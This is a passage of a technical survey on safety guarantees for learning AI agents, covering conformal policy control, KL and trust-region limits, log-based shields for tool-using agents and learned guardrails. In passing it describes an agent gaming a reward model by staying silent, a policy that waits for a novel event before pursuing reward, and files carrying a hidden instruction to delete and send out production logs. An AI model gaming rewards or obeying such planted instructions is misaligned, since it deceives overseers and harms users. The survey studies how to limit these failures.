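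The low figures are almost inevitable because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. More worryingly, these repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. Repeated samples from one model resemble an ensemble whose members share both weights and data, so it is unsurprising that they share mistakes.

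Reasoning before answering can make this worse. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two models, changing only whether the reasoning mode was on. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so overall accuracy did not suffer, but the remaining errors were harder to catch with a safety rule that treats agreement as certainty.

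Althoubi also found that turning reasoning on can reverse how a signal relates to correctness. In the same 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the words of the answer went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Someone who had fitted β to this signal in one mode would have had to refit it for the other.

Internal activity is more informative than agreement, at least for some errors. *TruthfulQA* is a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models often repeat with confidence. On these questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. For the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied, probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the kind of question they were trained on and 0.69 to 0.79 on another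 kind.

Adding a probe of a second language model, which read the first model's answers, raised the AUROC on the other kind of question to between 0.79 and 0.88. The second model helps because it tends to make different mistakes. On the questions where one model repeated an error, a larger model from another company also repeated an error only 9.6% of the time. This suggests that the ensemble in the folder example would work better if its members differed in their training data as well as their starting weights. Even at an AUROC of 0.88, a wrong answer looks more trustworthy than a right one about one time in eight, and an AUROC doesn't provide a value for β.

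Developers can use these signals more safely to decide what to test next. If the coding agent's confidence is low for a batch of exercises, they can train a copy on that batch and examine it first. An overconfident signal then leads to a poor choice of tests, as an overconfident GP does in LoSBO, but certification does not depend on the signal.

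## Can a limit on changes in behaviour replace a model of the world?

The methods described so far have to predict what an untried action will do. Conformal policy control, Prinster and colleagues' method, instead uses the change in the system's own action probabilities. It needs a reference policy (an earlier policy whose risk is known to be acceptable) and records of what happened when the system followed it.

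Suppose the coding agent has to free disk space at the end of each task. It can compress old files, delete files it created itself, or delete everything that looks unused. The third action is unsafe. The approved version chooses these actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Training that rewards speed changes these to 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, so the risk of an unsafe action rises from 5% to 60%.

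### Reweighting old records

Developers can estimate the new policy's risk without running it. Say they have 1,000 records from the reference policy, 50 of which show the third action. The new policy chooses that action 0.60/0.05 = 12 times as often, so they count each of the 50 records 12 times and get 600 unsafe actions per 1,000. This is importance weighting:

risk of new policy = average over the reference records of (new probability / reference probability) × loss

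The loss is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for a safe one. Nobody has to model what deleting a file does, because the records already contain the results. The calculation is valid as long as an action in a given situation has the same effects whichever policy chose it.

The likelihood ratio also works for tasks with many steps. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. In this sense, the likelihood ratio replaces a dynamics model.

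### Capping the change

The likelihood-ratio cap c limits how far the new policy can move from the reference policy:

capped probability of an action ∝ min(new probability, c × reference probability)

With c = 2, the limits for the three actions are 1.40, 0.50 and 0.10. Only the third limit has an effect, and it cuts 0.60 to 0.10. The three numbers are now 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, and dividing them by their sum, 0.50, gives the policy (0.20, 0.60, 0.20), which has a risk of 0.20. With c = 0.5, the numbers are 0.10, 0.125 and 0.025, their sum is 0.25, and the policy is (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), which has a risk of 0.10. The result is the reference policy when c is below about 0.14 and the new policy when c is 12 or more.

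Dividing by the sum raises the limit on the ratio from c to c divided by the sum, called the effective ratio here. The effective ratio is 4 at c = 2 and 2 at c = 0.5. At c = 2, the third action is four times as likely as under the reference policy.

A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, but rejection sampling avoids the sum. The system draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, c × reference probability / new probability), and draws again if it rejects the action. At c = 2 it always accepts the first two actions and accepts the third with probability 1/6, so it needs two draws on average. At c = 0.5 it needs four. For small caps, the system needs fewer draws if it draws from the reference policy instead and accepts with probability min(1, new probability / (c × reference probability)). At c = 0.5 this takes two draws on average. With either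 method, developers can change the cap without retraining.

### From cautious to bold

The developers want the largest cap that keeps the risk within their tolerance α, say 0.20. They could estimate the risk at many caps and pick the boldest one that looks safe, but that would favour caps whose risk the records happened to understate. Prinster and colleagues guard against this by adding an imaginary next action to the records and assuming the worst about it. It has a loss of 1 and the largest weight that any action could have:

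estimated risk = (Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ + w_max) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max)

Here wᵢ is the capped probability of the action in record i divided by the action's probability under the policy that produced the record. The search starts at the smallest cap, where the system follows the reference policy, and raises the cap until the estimate exceeds α.

The table shows the estimates if the records happen to match the reference probabilities exactly.

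| Policy | True risk | Estimate, 20 records | Estimate, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.051 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.102 |
| c = 2 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.203 |
| New policy, no cap | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.605 |

With 20 records, the search stops at about c = 0.67, where the true risk is 0.11. With 1,000 records, it reaches about c = 1.96, where the true risk is just under 0.20. More data therefore lets the system act more boldly, as in SafeOpt, but without a GP.

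The search has to begin at the cautious end because raising the cap doesn't always raise the risk. If the second action were the unsafe one, the risk would be 0.25 under the reference policy, 0.50 at c = 0.5, 0.60 at c = 2 and 0.30 with no cap. Ordinary conformal risk control, the method that Prinster and colleagues extend, doesn't cover this case because it assumes that moving its setting in the safe direction never increases the loss.

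The imaginary action also limits how small a risk anyone can certify. If all the weights are equal, n records with no losses still give an estimate of 1/(n + 1). The standard rule, as stated in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026), has the same minimum because it subtracts 1/(n + 1) from the tolerance before comparing the tolerance with the recorded losses. Certifying a risk of 5% therefore takes at least 19 records, and certifying a risk of one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999. Unequal weights usually raise the minimum. At c = 2, the 20 records in the example would give an estimate of 0.17 even if every recorded action had been harmless.

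### The guarantee and its stability term

Prinster and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and 1,

expected loss of the next action ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · s

The number s measures how much the chosen cap depends on any one record. It is an upper limit on the average relative difference between two caps, both calibrated on the records plus the next action, but with a different single item left out each time. With α = 0.20 and s = 0.05, the guarantee is 0.24 instead of 0.20. If a single record can double the cap, the guarantee is nearly worthless.

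The theorem assumes that the reference policy's true risk is at most α and that all the policies give nonzero probability to the same actions. It also assumes that the reference policy passes the conservative test. If it fails the test, the system keeps using the reference policy.

SafeOpt's proof needs a limit on how fast the world's response can change, which engineers rarely know. Here, only the policy has to change smoothly as the cap changes, and it always does. If c rises by 10%, no action's probability can change by more than a factor of 1.1. This is the method's main advantage over a GP. Its main weakness is that developers don't know s in advance. Angelopoulos shows how to estimate such stability terms for a related class of problems, but an estimate can be too low. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that the correction can be small when the losses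 are smooth and the sample is large. In the disk-space example, the team can't rely on this, since it has only 20 records and only one shows an unsafe action.

### Feedback covariate shift

Reweighting is an old remedy for data that come from the wrong distribution. It becomes harder to justify when the system used those same data to decide what to do next. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, defined this situation as feedback covariate shift:

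1. Somebody collects training data, with inputs from some distribution.
2. The data determine a new distribution of inputs.
3. The next input comes from that new distribution, but the relation between inputs and results stays the same.

One example is a protein engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to design a better protein. The engineer selects the design because the model predicts a high value for it, so that prediction is less trustworthy than the model's average accuracy suggests.

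To cover 90% of new cases, conformal prediction extends the range on each side of a prediction by about the error that 90% of known cases stay below. This guarantee holds if known and new cases are interchangeable. Fannjiang and colleagues restored it for a single round of design by weighting each known case by how much more likely the design process was to pick it than the original data collection was. The weights account for how slightly different data would have changed the design process. As with ordinary calibration, the coverage holds only on average.

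A system that keeps gathering data shifts its own distribution in every round. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the theory to many rounds and, in principle, to any data. The general version needs the probability of the data in every possible order, and 20 records and one new case have about 5 × 10¹⁹ orders. They derived versions that a computer can run for particular kinds of feedback. In simulated protein design and active learning, these versions kept their coverage where other methods lost it.

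These earlier methods describe how uncertain predictions are under a policy that is already fixed. Using the resulting ranges to choose the policy makes it depend on the calibration data in a way the proofs don't allow for. Conformal policy control makes that choice part of the calibration. Its exact weights depend on every possible ordering of the data, so the software treats all past records as if they came from a single average of the past policies, and estimates w_max from samples. The theorem covers only the exact weights.

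### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the calibration method without a policy cap. Other researchers had split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions into single claims. Prinster and colleagues kept the claims in which the model was most confident and tried to limit the share of these that were false. This share can rise when the filter gets stricter. If the only false claim among four is the one with the highest confidence, keeping just that claim raises the share from 25% to 100%. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives. A language model had judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so the guarantee applies only to that model's judgements.

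The second experiment is the closest to self-directed data collection. A learner started with 48 records from a safe region and chose ten more, one at a time, preferring those it was most uncertain about. The datasets covered a robot arm, aircraft-wing noise and medical spending. The researchers invented the constraint. It made a record more likely to be off limits if its features combined in an unusual way, and a learner that seeks uncertainty is drawn to those records. With a risk limit of 0.2, the method kept violations at the target while the learner's predictions improved. In some cases they became more accurate than those of a learner with no limit, which may be partly because records that broke the constraint also had noisier labels.

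In the third, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial test problem that imitates protein design. Sequences that break the problem's rules are infeasible, like a protein that cells can't produce. The reference policy learned from improvements found by an earlier search, and the researchers then trained the model for 20 rounds on its own scored designs. The share of infeasible sequences soon exceeded 80% without a cap, but with one it stayed close to whatever limit the researchers set, and the designs still improved.

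Limits above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. This is useful in a laboratory, but a system that may fail in 60% of its trials is not safe in any ordinary sense. None of the experiments tested the method at the very low failure rates needed when a failure could cause severe harm.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The risk limit applies to an average over situations and over possible sets of calibration records. A coding agent with a 5% risk could be safe on nine tenths of its tasks and cause harm in half of the rest. Prinster and colleagues say that an average is useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular case.

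An average over possible deployments may not satisfy an organisation that has only one deployment. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a hospital whose medical assistant retrains every week, and whose contract allows automatic checks to flag at most 5% of the answers it releases. An early run of bad answers breaches the contract, however good the long-run average. Their method releases only answers in which the model is confident enough, and keeps a running score for each of 15 possible confidence thresholds. The score starts at 1. With a stake of 0.5, each answer that meets the threshold multiplies the score by 1.025 if it passes the check and by 0.525 if it fails. If a threshold's true failure rate is 5% or more, the score tends not to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. So a score of 20 is good evidence that the threshold is safe,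 no matter when the score gets there. Reaching 20 takes 122 passes if no answer fails, and more if any do. Testing 15 thresholds at once requires a higher score.

With high probability, the failure rate among released answers then always stays below the limit plus a margin that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers, provided that retraining doesn't change the failure rates too quickly. Of ten methods that Khosravi and Huo compared, theirs was the only one that kept to this limit in every test without refusing to answer. The method needs an automatic check on every answer, including those it withholds, and its guarantee doesn't cover harms the check can't detect.

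Conformal policy control can also miss harms that nobody has measured, because every calibration record needs a loss. If the coding agent deletes a file that nobody misses for a month, the record shows no harm. The cap still offers some protection without a recorded loss. If the reference policy does some kind of damage once in a million tasks and the effective ratio never exceeds 4, the capped policy does that damage at most four times in a million, even if nobody has thought of it. SafeOpt, by contrast, protects only against harms that its safety functions measure.

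Both kinds of protection assume that the mix of situations stays the same. If users bring the agent riskier tasks because it has become more capable, the old records no longer match its tasks and developers have to calibrate again. The system must also be able to compute the probability of its actions. A language model can do this for the text it writes. But if it reasons before answering, many lines of reasoning may lead to the same answer, so the cap has to apply to the reasoning and the answer together.

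Long tasks are another problem. If the limit lets each of 100 steps become 1.1 times as likely, it lets the whole sequence become almost 14,000 times as likely. A cap on the whole sequence avoids this, but rejection sampling then has to discard complete sequences. The agent can discard text it hasn't sent or work in a sandbox, but not commands it has already run on a customer's machine.

### KL penalties and trust regions

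Developers already limit how far training moves a language model, most often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(new, reference) = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / reference probability)

In the disk-space example, the divergence from the reference policy is 0.19 nats at c = 0.5, 0.55 nats at c = 2 and 1.35 nats with no cap. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward.

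The divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a rare action becomes far more common. An action whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 nats, less than half the divergence at c = 0.5. An effective ratio of 2 would limit the same action to two in a million. A policy with an effective ratio of r has a divergence of at most ln r, so limiting the ratio also limits the divergence.

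Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, works directly with likelihood ratios. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) explains that PPO compares the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with its probability under the policy that generated the training text. Once the ratio has moved beyond 1 − ε or 1 + ε in the direction that training favours, PPO no longer rewards moving it further. This creates a trust region, within which training can rely on its recent data. The limit is meant to keep training stable, but it is much looser than it looks. PPO removes the incentive for larger changes without forbidding them, and the comparison policy is updated as training generates new text. The limit also applies to each token separately, so with ε = 0.2, a 100-token answer could become 80 million times as likely even if every token stayed within its limit.

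Prinster and colleagues object that no penalty weight or trust-region size corresponds to a failure rate, so developers have to try several values and see how much harm each one allows, which is what safe exploration is supposed to avoid. In an additional test with a risk limit of 0.4, a standard optimizer with a learned constraint exceeded the limit at all three settings the researchers tried. The same optimizer with a calibrated cap stayed well below it and did about as well on the task.

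### Closeness to an imitation

A reference policy is often a model trained to imitate people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to such a model without behaving like the people it imitates.

In the paper's simplest case, a trusted person never takes a certain action. Because this can't be known for certain, the imitation gives the action a tiny probability. A new policy identical to the imitation therefore has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the person.

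The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator in situations that have never occurred. The imitator treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the data, there is a slightly longer one that behaves the same until some new event and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the data equally well, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the second program is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. A new policy can therefore wait for the event, switch to pursuing reward, and stay within a divergence limit that depends on Δ and not on the length of the agent's life. More training data barely help, since simple new events keep occurring.

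No real system is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral was the reference policy, and the agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward model scored as neutral, and once the silence had begun, staying silent used little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the 20-nat agent beat the original model only 11% of the time.

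With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. The experiment supports the claim that training amplifies simple behaviours that an imitation hasn't ruled out. The theorem also relies on the most rewarding behaviours being simple, which the experiment doesn't show.

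### Does the argument defeat a likelihood-ratio cap?

A limit on changes in behaviour can partly replace a model of the world. In the simplest case, the new policy is the imitation, so every ratio is 1 and no cap can detect a problem. The proof of the main theorem also applies here, because it limits the ratio for every sequence of actions to 2^Δ. If Δ is 10 bits, a cap of 1,024 on the ratio over the agent's lifetime does not rule out the harmful policy.

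A tight cap still limits harm much better than a KL budget. Suppose the imitation does something harmful once in 1,000 tasks and the trusted person never does. A budget of 7 nats allows the new policy to do it in every task, while an effective ratio of 4 allows it in at most 0.4% of tasks. The cap limits harm to a multiple of the imitation's own failure rate, so developers have to measure that rate. They can't infer it from the good behaviour of the people it imitates. This matters for conformal policy control because Prinster and colleagues allow the reference policy to be a model trained on known safe actions.

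The cap c alone can be misleading. If the new policy takes the harmful action 99% of the time, a cap of 2 leaves a risk of 17%, because renormalizing raises the effective ratio to 167. Calibration with a tolerance of 5% would detect this, since the estimated risk would be about 17% even with 1,000 harmless records. The estimate stays that high because the imaginary next action is weighted so heavily.

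Calibration can't do the same for situations missing from the records, which are the ones the theorem is about. If the mix of situations is stable, new kinds should be rare enough for the average risk to stay within the limit, but a long-lived agent can wait for one. A cap on each answer also lets the total change build up across answers, as it does across the steps of a long task. With an effective ratio of 2 per answer, 15 answers allow a larger total change than the 10-nat budget did.

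Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitation. It keeps several plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if three explanations give the disk-space actions probabilities of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), (0.68, 0.30, 0.02) and (0.75, 0.25, 0), the pessimistic imitation is (0.68, 0.25, 0), and the agent asks for help in the remaining 7% of cases. If the true explanation is among the three, the imitation never gives an action more probability than the person does. A likelihood-ratio cap applied to this imitation would then limit the agent relative to the person, as long as the agent uses the leftover probability to ask for help instead of renormalizing. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitation for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but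 they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because the true explanation may be missing from the ensemble.

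## Can a safe region be computed from an agent's logs or internal states?

A cap on changes in behaviour limits how much more often an agent takes a risky action, but developers need a model of consequences to tell which step of a task leads towards harm. If they don't have one, they may be able to build a small one from the logs that agents already keep. They can also train a network to predict trouble from the agent's internal representation of its situation.

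### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

The full state of a tool-using language model is its whole transcript of prompts, tool calls and replies so far. Long transcripts rarely repeat, so we can't learn what usually follows a given one by counting past cases. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces the transcript with a short list of true-or-false facts. Engineers choose the facts for each application, such as whether the agent has write access or is in a protected folder. Four such facts give at most 16 states. The actions are types of tool call, such as "read" or "delete", plus HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the task.

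The logs then reduce to a table that counts how often each next state followed each state-action pair. A shield between the model and its tools lists the actions permitted in each state, always including HALT.

The method relies on four assumptions:

1. **The facts are sufficient.** Once the current facts and the action are known, the rest of the transcript gives no further information about the next state.
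2. **Harm is permanent.** A task that has reached a harmful state stays there.
3. **Stopping is safe.** HALT is available in every state where harm has not yet happened, and it never causes harm.
4. **Effects do not depend on the model.** The same action in the same state has the same range of effects, whichever language model chose it.

Engineers must also list the states that could follow each pair, though they don't need to know the probabilities. If they leave out a possible state, the guarantee does not hold. Including extra states only makes the result more cautious.

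### Working backwards from harm

Let risk(s, k) be the highest probability of harm within the next k actions, starting from state s. It is 1 in a harmful state and 0 after HALT. In any other state it is 0 when no actions are left, and otherwise

risk(s, k) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, k − 1)

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ follows action a in state s.

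Suppose an agent can request write access and, once it has access, delete a live database. Each action works 90% of the time. With one action left, the risk of deletion is 0.9 if the agent already has access and 0 if it doesn't. With two actions left and no access yet, the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, although requesting access does no harm by itself. If the shield forbids the deletion, the risk falls to zero.

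The real probabilities are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from the logs and then assume the worst values that the data leave plausible. For each pair, the plausible values are those within a certain radius of the estimate, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

radius = √((2/n) · ln((2^m − 2) · R / δ))

n is the number of observations of the pair, m is the number of states that could follow it, R is the number of pairs, and δ is the chance that at least one range excludes the true probabilities. Shifting probability from one outcome to another changes two values, so the probability of the most dangerous outcome can rise by at most half the radius. If the logs contain too few observations of a pair, every combination of probabilities over its possible outcomes counts as plausible, so an untried action that could cause harm counts as certain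 to cause it.

Agents choose their actions based on earlier results, so the number of records for an action can depend on what those records contain. This happens, for example, when an agent stops using a tool after its first failure. Engineers therefore fix the number of records, n, for each pair before looking at the logs, and use only the first n.

An algorithm builds the shield by first permitting every action. It then forbids one action at a time, preferring those that reduce the risk most and that the task needs least, until the risk is within the chosen limit. It can always meet the limit by forbidding everything except HALT, but that shield would be useless. The same logs can be used both to choose the shield and to certify it, because the plausible ranges hold for all shields at once.

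### Why a new language model needs no new certificate

The formula assumes the worst permitted action at every step, so the limit on risk is the same for a careful model, a random one and one that an attacker has taken over. The logs are needed only to estimate how the environment responds, which under the fourth assumption stays the same for the next model. The certificate therefore still covers an agent that retrains on its own records, even if it has a new policy every few hours, provided that the environment, tools, permissions, chosen facts and definition of harm stay the same.

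*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also reduces logs to a few facts, but its model describes the agent's own habits, such as how often it leaves the kitchen with the stove on. If the agent's language model is replaced, those habits may change, so developers would have to collect new logs. In simulated household tasks, the agent without a monitor was unsafe 40.6% of the time and completed 59.4% of tasks. A monitor that stopped the agent at the strictest setting reduced unsafe outcomes to 2.6%, but it also reduced completed tasks to 10.4%. When the monitor added a warning to the agent's prompt instead, unsafe outcomes were 14.1% and completed tasks were 47.7%. Each model came from 30 runs, whereas a formal guarantee for these tasks would have required between 530 and 100,000 runs.

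The fourth assumption is plausible for a file system, which deletes a file in the same way for everyone. It is doubtful when the environment includes people. If one of the facts is whether the user has approved a deletion, a more persuasive model may get approval more often with the same type of request, which would make the old estimates wrong.

### No unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells with a dangerous block in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk. They built a shield from 12,000 logged episodes with a risk limit of 10%. The certified upper bound on risk over 16 moves was 7.2%, and the true worst case was 0.9%. They also drew 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the certified bound every time. Discarding surplus records made the shields much stricter. The 12,000-episode shield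 forbade 50.5% of the available state–action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if it could have used every record.

The second environment was a small file system with five tools. The agent had to get confirmation and then make an authorized change to production files. It could do harm by changing or deleting those files without confirmation, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either. One shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact. It certified zero risk because the logs contained no harm, but a worst-case agent under this shield caused harm every time. The shield that used plausible ranges for the probabilities blocked the dangerous sequences while forbidding only 4.2% of the pairs. A simpler rule, which forbade every pair seen fewer than ten times, was also safe but forbade 80.2%.

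This shield also certified zero risk. That result must come mainly from the engineers' lists, in which no series of permitted calls leads to harm. Counting alone couldn't have produced it, because even with 4,000 observations per pair, the radius formula allows an unseen harmful outcome a probability of about 3%.

They then put the same shield, without refitting it, in front of three open language models from the Qwen2.5 family with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model ran at two randomness settings, making seven controllers including the scripted agent. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. For any one controller, 150 safe episodes show with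 95% confidence only that its unsafe rate with the shield is below 2%. The certificate gives a stronger guarantee, but only if its assumptions hold.

The shield didn't always make the agents less useful. After blocking a call, it let the model try again and halted the task only at the fourth refusal in a row. The 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 55.3% of episodes with or without the shield. In the less random setting, the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because a refusal made it go back for the confirmation it had skipped. Nobody could have predicted this improvement from the original logs. Ray (2026) proves more generally in *What Can Be Enforced?* that blocking an agent can change what it proposes next, so logs collected without a filter may not show how well the agent will work with one. The certified risk doesn't have this problem because it already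 accounts for every permitted choice.

### The price of rare harms

A certificate built from counts needs a great deal of data if the harm is rare. Suppose there are 50 state–action pairs with three possible outcomes each, one of them harmful, and the developers want 95% confidence. They have 500 observations of each pair and have never seen the harmful outcome. The radius is

√((2/500) · ln(6 · 50 / 0.05)) ≈ 0.187

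The harmful outcome may therefore still have a probability of half that, or 0.093. If the agent can take such an action at each of ten steps, the certified risk for the task is about 62%, even though none of the 25,000 recorded actions caused harm.

Much of this caution comes from using a formula that has to work for any mix of outcomes. A binomial bound, which covers only how often one outcome occurs, is much tighter here. The error allowance for each pair is 0.05/50 = 0.001, and the bound is 1 − 0.001^(1/500), or about 0.014. Over ten steps, that gives a risk of about 13%.

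The gap widens for rarer harms. To lower the limit for each pair to one in 10,000, the developers would need about 69,000 clean observations per pair with the binomial bound and about 435 million with the radius formula. This is because the binomial bound for an unseen outcome is inversely proportional to the number of observations, while the radius is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number. The radius formula has the advantage of staying valid for average probabilities even if the true ones vary from visit to visit.

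Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from binomial intervals, one for each possible outcome. In the example, their version would give a limit of about 0.017. They also point out that no number of observations can prove an unseen outcome impossible. Someone therefore has to know which outcomes are possible, or a minimum probability that every possible outcome meets, and developers don't know that minimum for rare harms. In their simulations, shields based on exact estimates often broke the safety requirement when data were limited, while shields based on intervals met it. With very few samples, however, the intervals were sometimes too wide to build any acceptable shield. Their method also draws a set number of samples for every pair from a simulator, which ordinary logs don't provide.

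### When the facts leave something out

A list of facts that is too short can distort the probabilities. Baheri and Wei test for this by checking whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. With the full list for the file system, none of the 15 pairs with enough data showed such a dependence. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, four of seven pairs did. A list can pass this test and still be too short, because the test covers only the pairs in the logs and looks only one step back.

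They also calculate how much a small violation raises the risk. If the hidden history can shift the outcome probabilities by a distance of at most e, the certified risk rises by at most e/2 per step. With the confirmation fact removed, the largest shift they measured was 0.18. Over ten steps, a shift of that size could add up to 0.9 to the risk, which would make the certificate nearly useless.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) provides some evidence of such dependence in more realistic agents. It reduced 357 runs of a language-model agent to five levels of risk. The current level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, and the last three levels together did so 83.6% of the time. But the model doesn't include the agent's action, so some of the dependence may come from how the agent chooses, which Baheri and Wei's method allows for, rather than from how the environment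 responds.

If the list of facts omits the harm itself, no test on the logs will reveal it. Suppose a coding agent's list covers deleted files but not leaked passwords. The agent could then send passwords to a stranger in every task and still have a certified risk of zero. A likelihood-ratio cap would limit how much more often the agent did this than the reference policy, but the shield would not limit it.

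Some facts are also hard to establish. Ray describes a payments assistant that must stay below a daily transfer limit and must never email personal data to an unapproved recipient. A program can add up transfers exactly, but detecting personal data in an email requires a classifier, and rewording the email may cause it to make a mistake. If the classifier is wrong, the shield looks up the wrong state and may permit a call that it should block.

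### A filter that does not explore

More logs can make a shield less restrictive. On the grid, shields built from 12,000 episodes blocked fewer moves than those built from 2,500, and the average true worst-case risk rose from 0.2% to 0.8%, still far below the 10% limit. In this limited sense, the safe region grows with data, as in SafeOpt.

The filter doesn't gather those data itself, though. An agent behind it never takes a forbidden action, so its logs never contain the results that might justify permitting that action. SafeOpt avoids this problem because a kernel or a Lipschitz constant lets it use measurements at its expanders to estimate the safety of settings outside the region. Here the estimate for each pair is made separately, so a thousand harmless deletions in one state provide no evidence about deletion in another. Developers would have to obtain the missing records elsewhere,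 perhaps from a sandbox that responds like the real system.

Repeated certification also weakens the overall guarantee. If a team updates its shield every month at 95% confidence, the method guarantees only that the chance of the first ten certificates all being valid is at least 50%. To keep 95% confidence for the whole series, the team would have to divide the 5% error allowance among the updates and accept wider ranges.

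### Guardrails that learn to recover

Some situations don't reduce to a short list of facts. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) instead train a guardrail to recognize dangerous situations from the text that an agent receives. The input z is an encoding of the recent observations and actions. A margin function measures how far the world is from failure. For a shopping agent with a budget, for instance, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. The safety value is

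value(z) = max over policies of (lowest margin at any future time)

A negative value means that the agent will eventually fail whatever it does. The safe set contains every z with a value of at least zero. The guardrail estimates this value for each action the agent proposes. It lets the action through if the estimate is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate. The same network therefore flags unsafe actions and provides the backup policy.

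Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model with 1 billion parameters to estimate the value by trial and error in a simulator. After each action, training moves the estimate towards

target = (1 − κ) · margin + κ · min(margin, best value from the next state)

where κ is slightly below 1. Suppose a simulated car is still 2 metres from an obstacle, but the best value from its next state is −0.5. With κ = 0.99, the target is 0.02 − 0.495, or about −0.48. The network thus learns that the car is already in trouble, even though it hasn't hit anything.

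In the main test, the car moved at a constant speed and had to steer around two obstacles to reach a goal. The table shows the results when each guardrail did all the steering. (The training formula for this test also takes the goal into account.)

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Network given exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Pandya and colleagues' guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
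| Model trained on another model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, not trained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Training on consequences clearly helped. A monitor trained only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash improved safety much less, even with a capable steering policy to take over, because its alarm often came too late for the policy to turn.

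The other tests give weaker evidence. In the shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout and had to stay within $50. The guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. In another task, the guardrail advised a simulated driver. When it stepped in only at risky moments, the driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. But the researchers told the guardrail which way to steer, so this task tested how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find a safe action.

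Each guardrail has one fixed definition of failure, so a new safety rule requires new training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, a 2026 paper on robots, proposes a filter that takes the rule as a written instruction, which would let one trained filter enforce many rules.

### Predicting where a text is heading

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the same idea to text as a model writes it. The state is the model's internal activity at one layer for the latest token. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and the margin is 0.5 minus that probability. A small network learns to predict the lowest margin the text will reach if the model continues without interference. If this prediction falls below a threshold, the method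 tries small random changes to the internal activity and keeps the one with the highest predicted margin.

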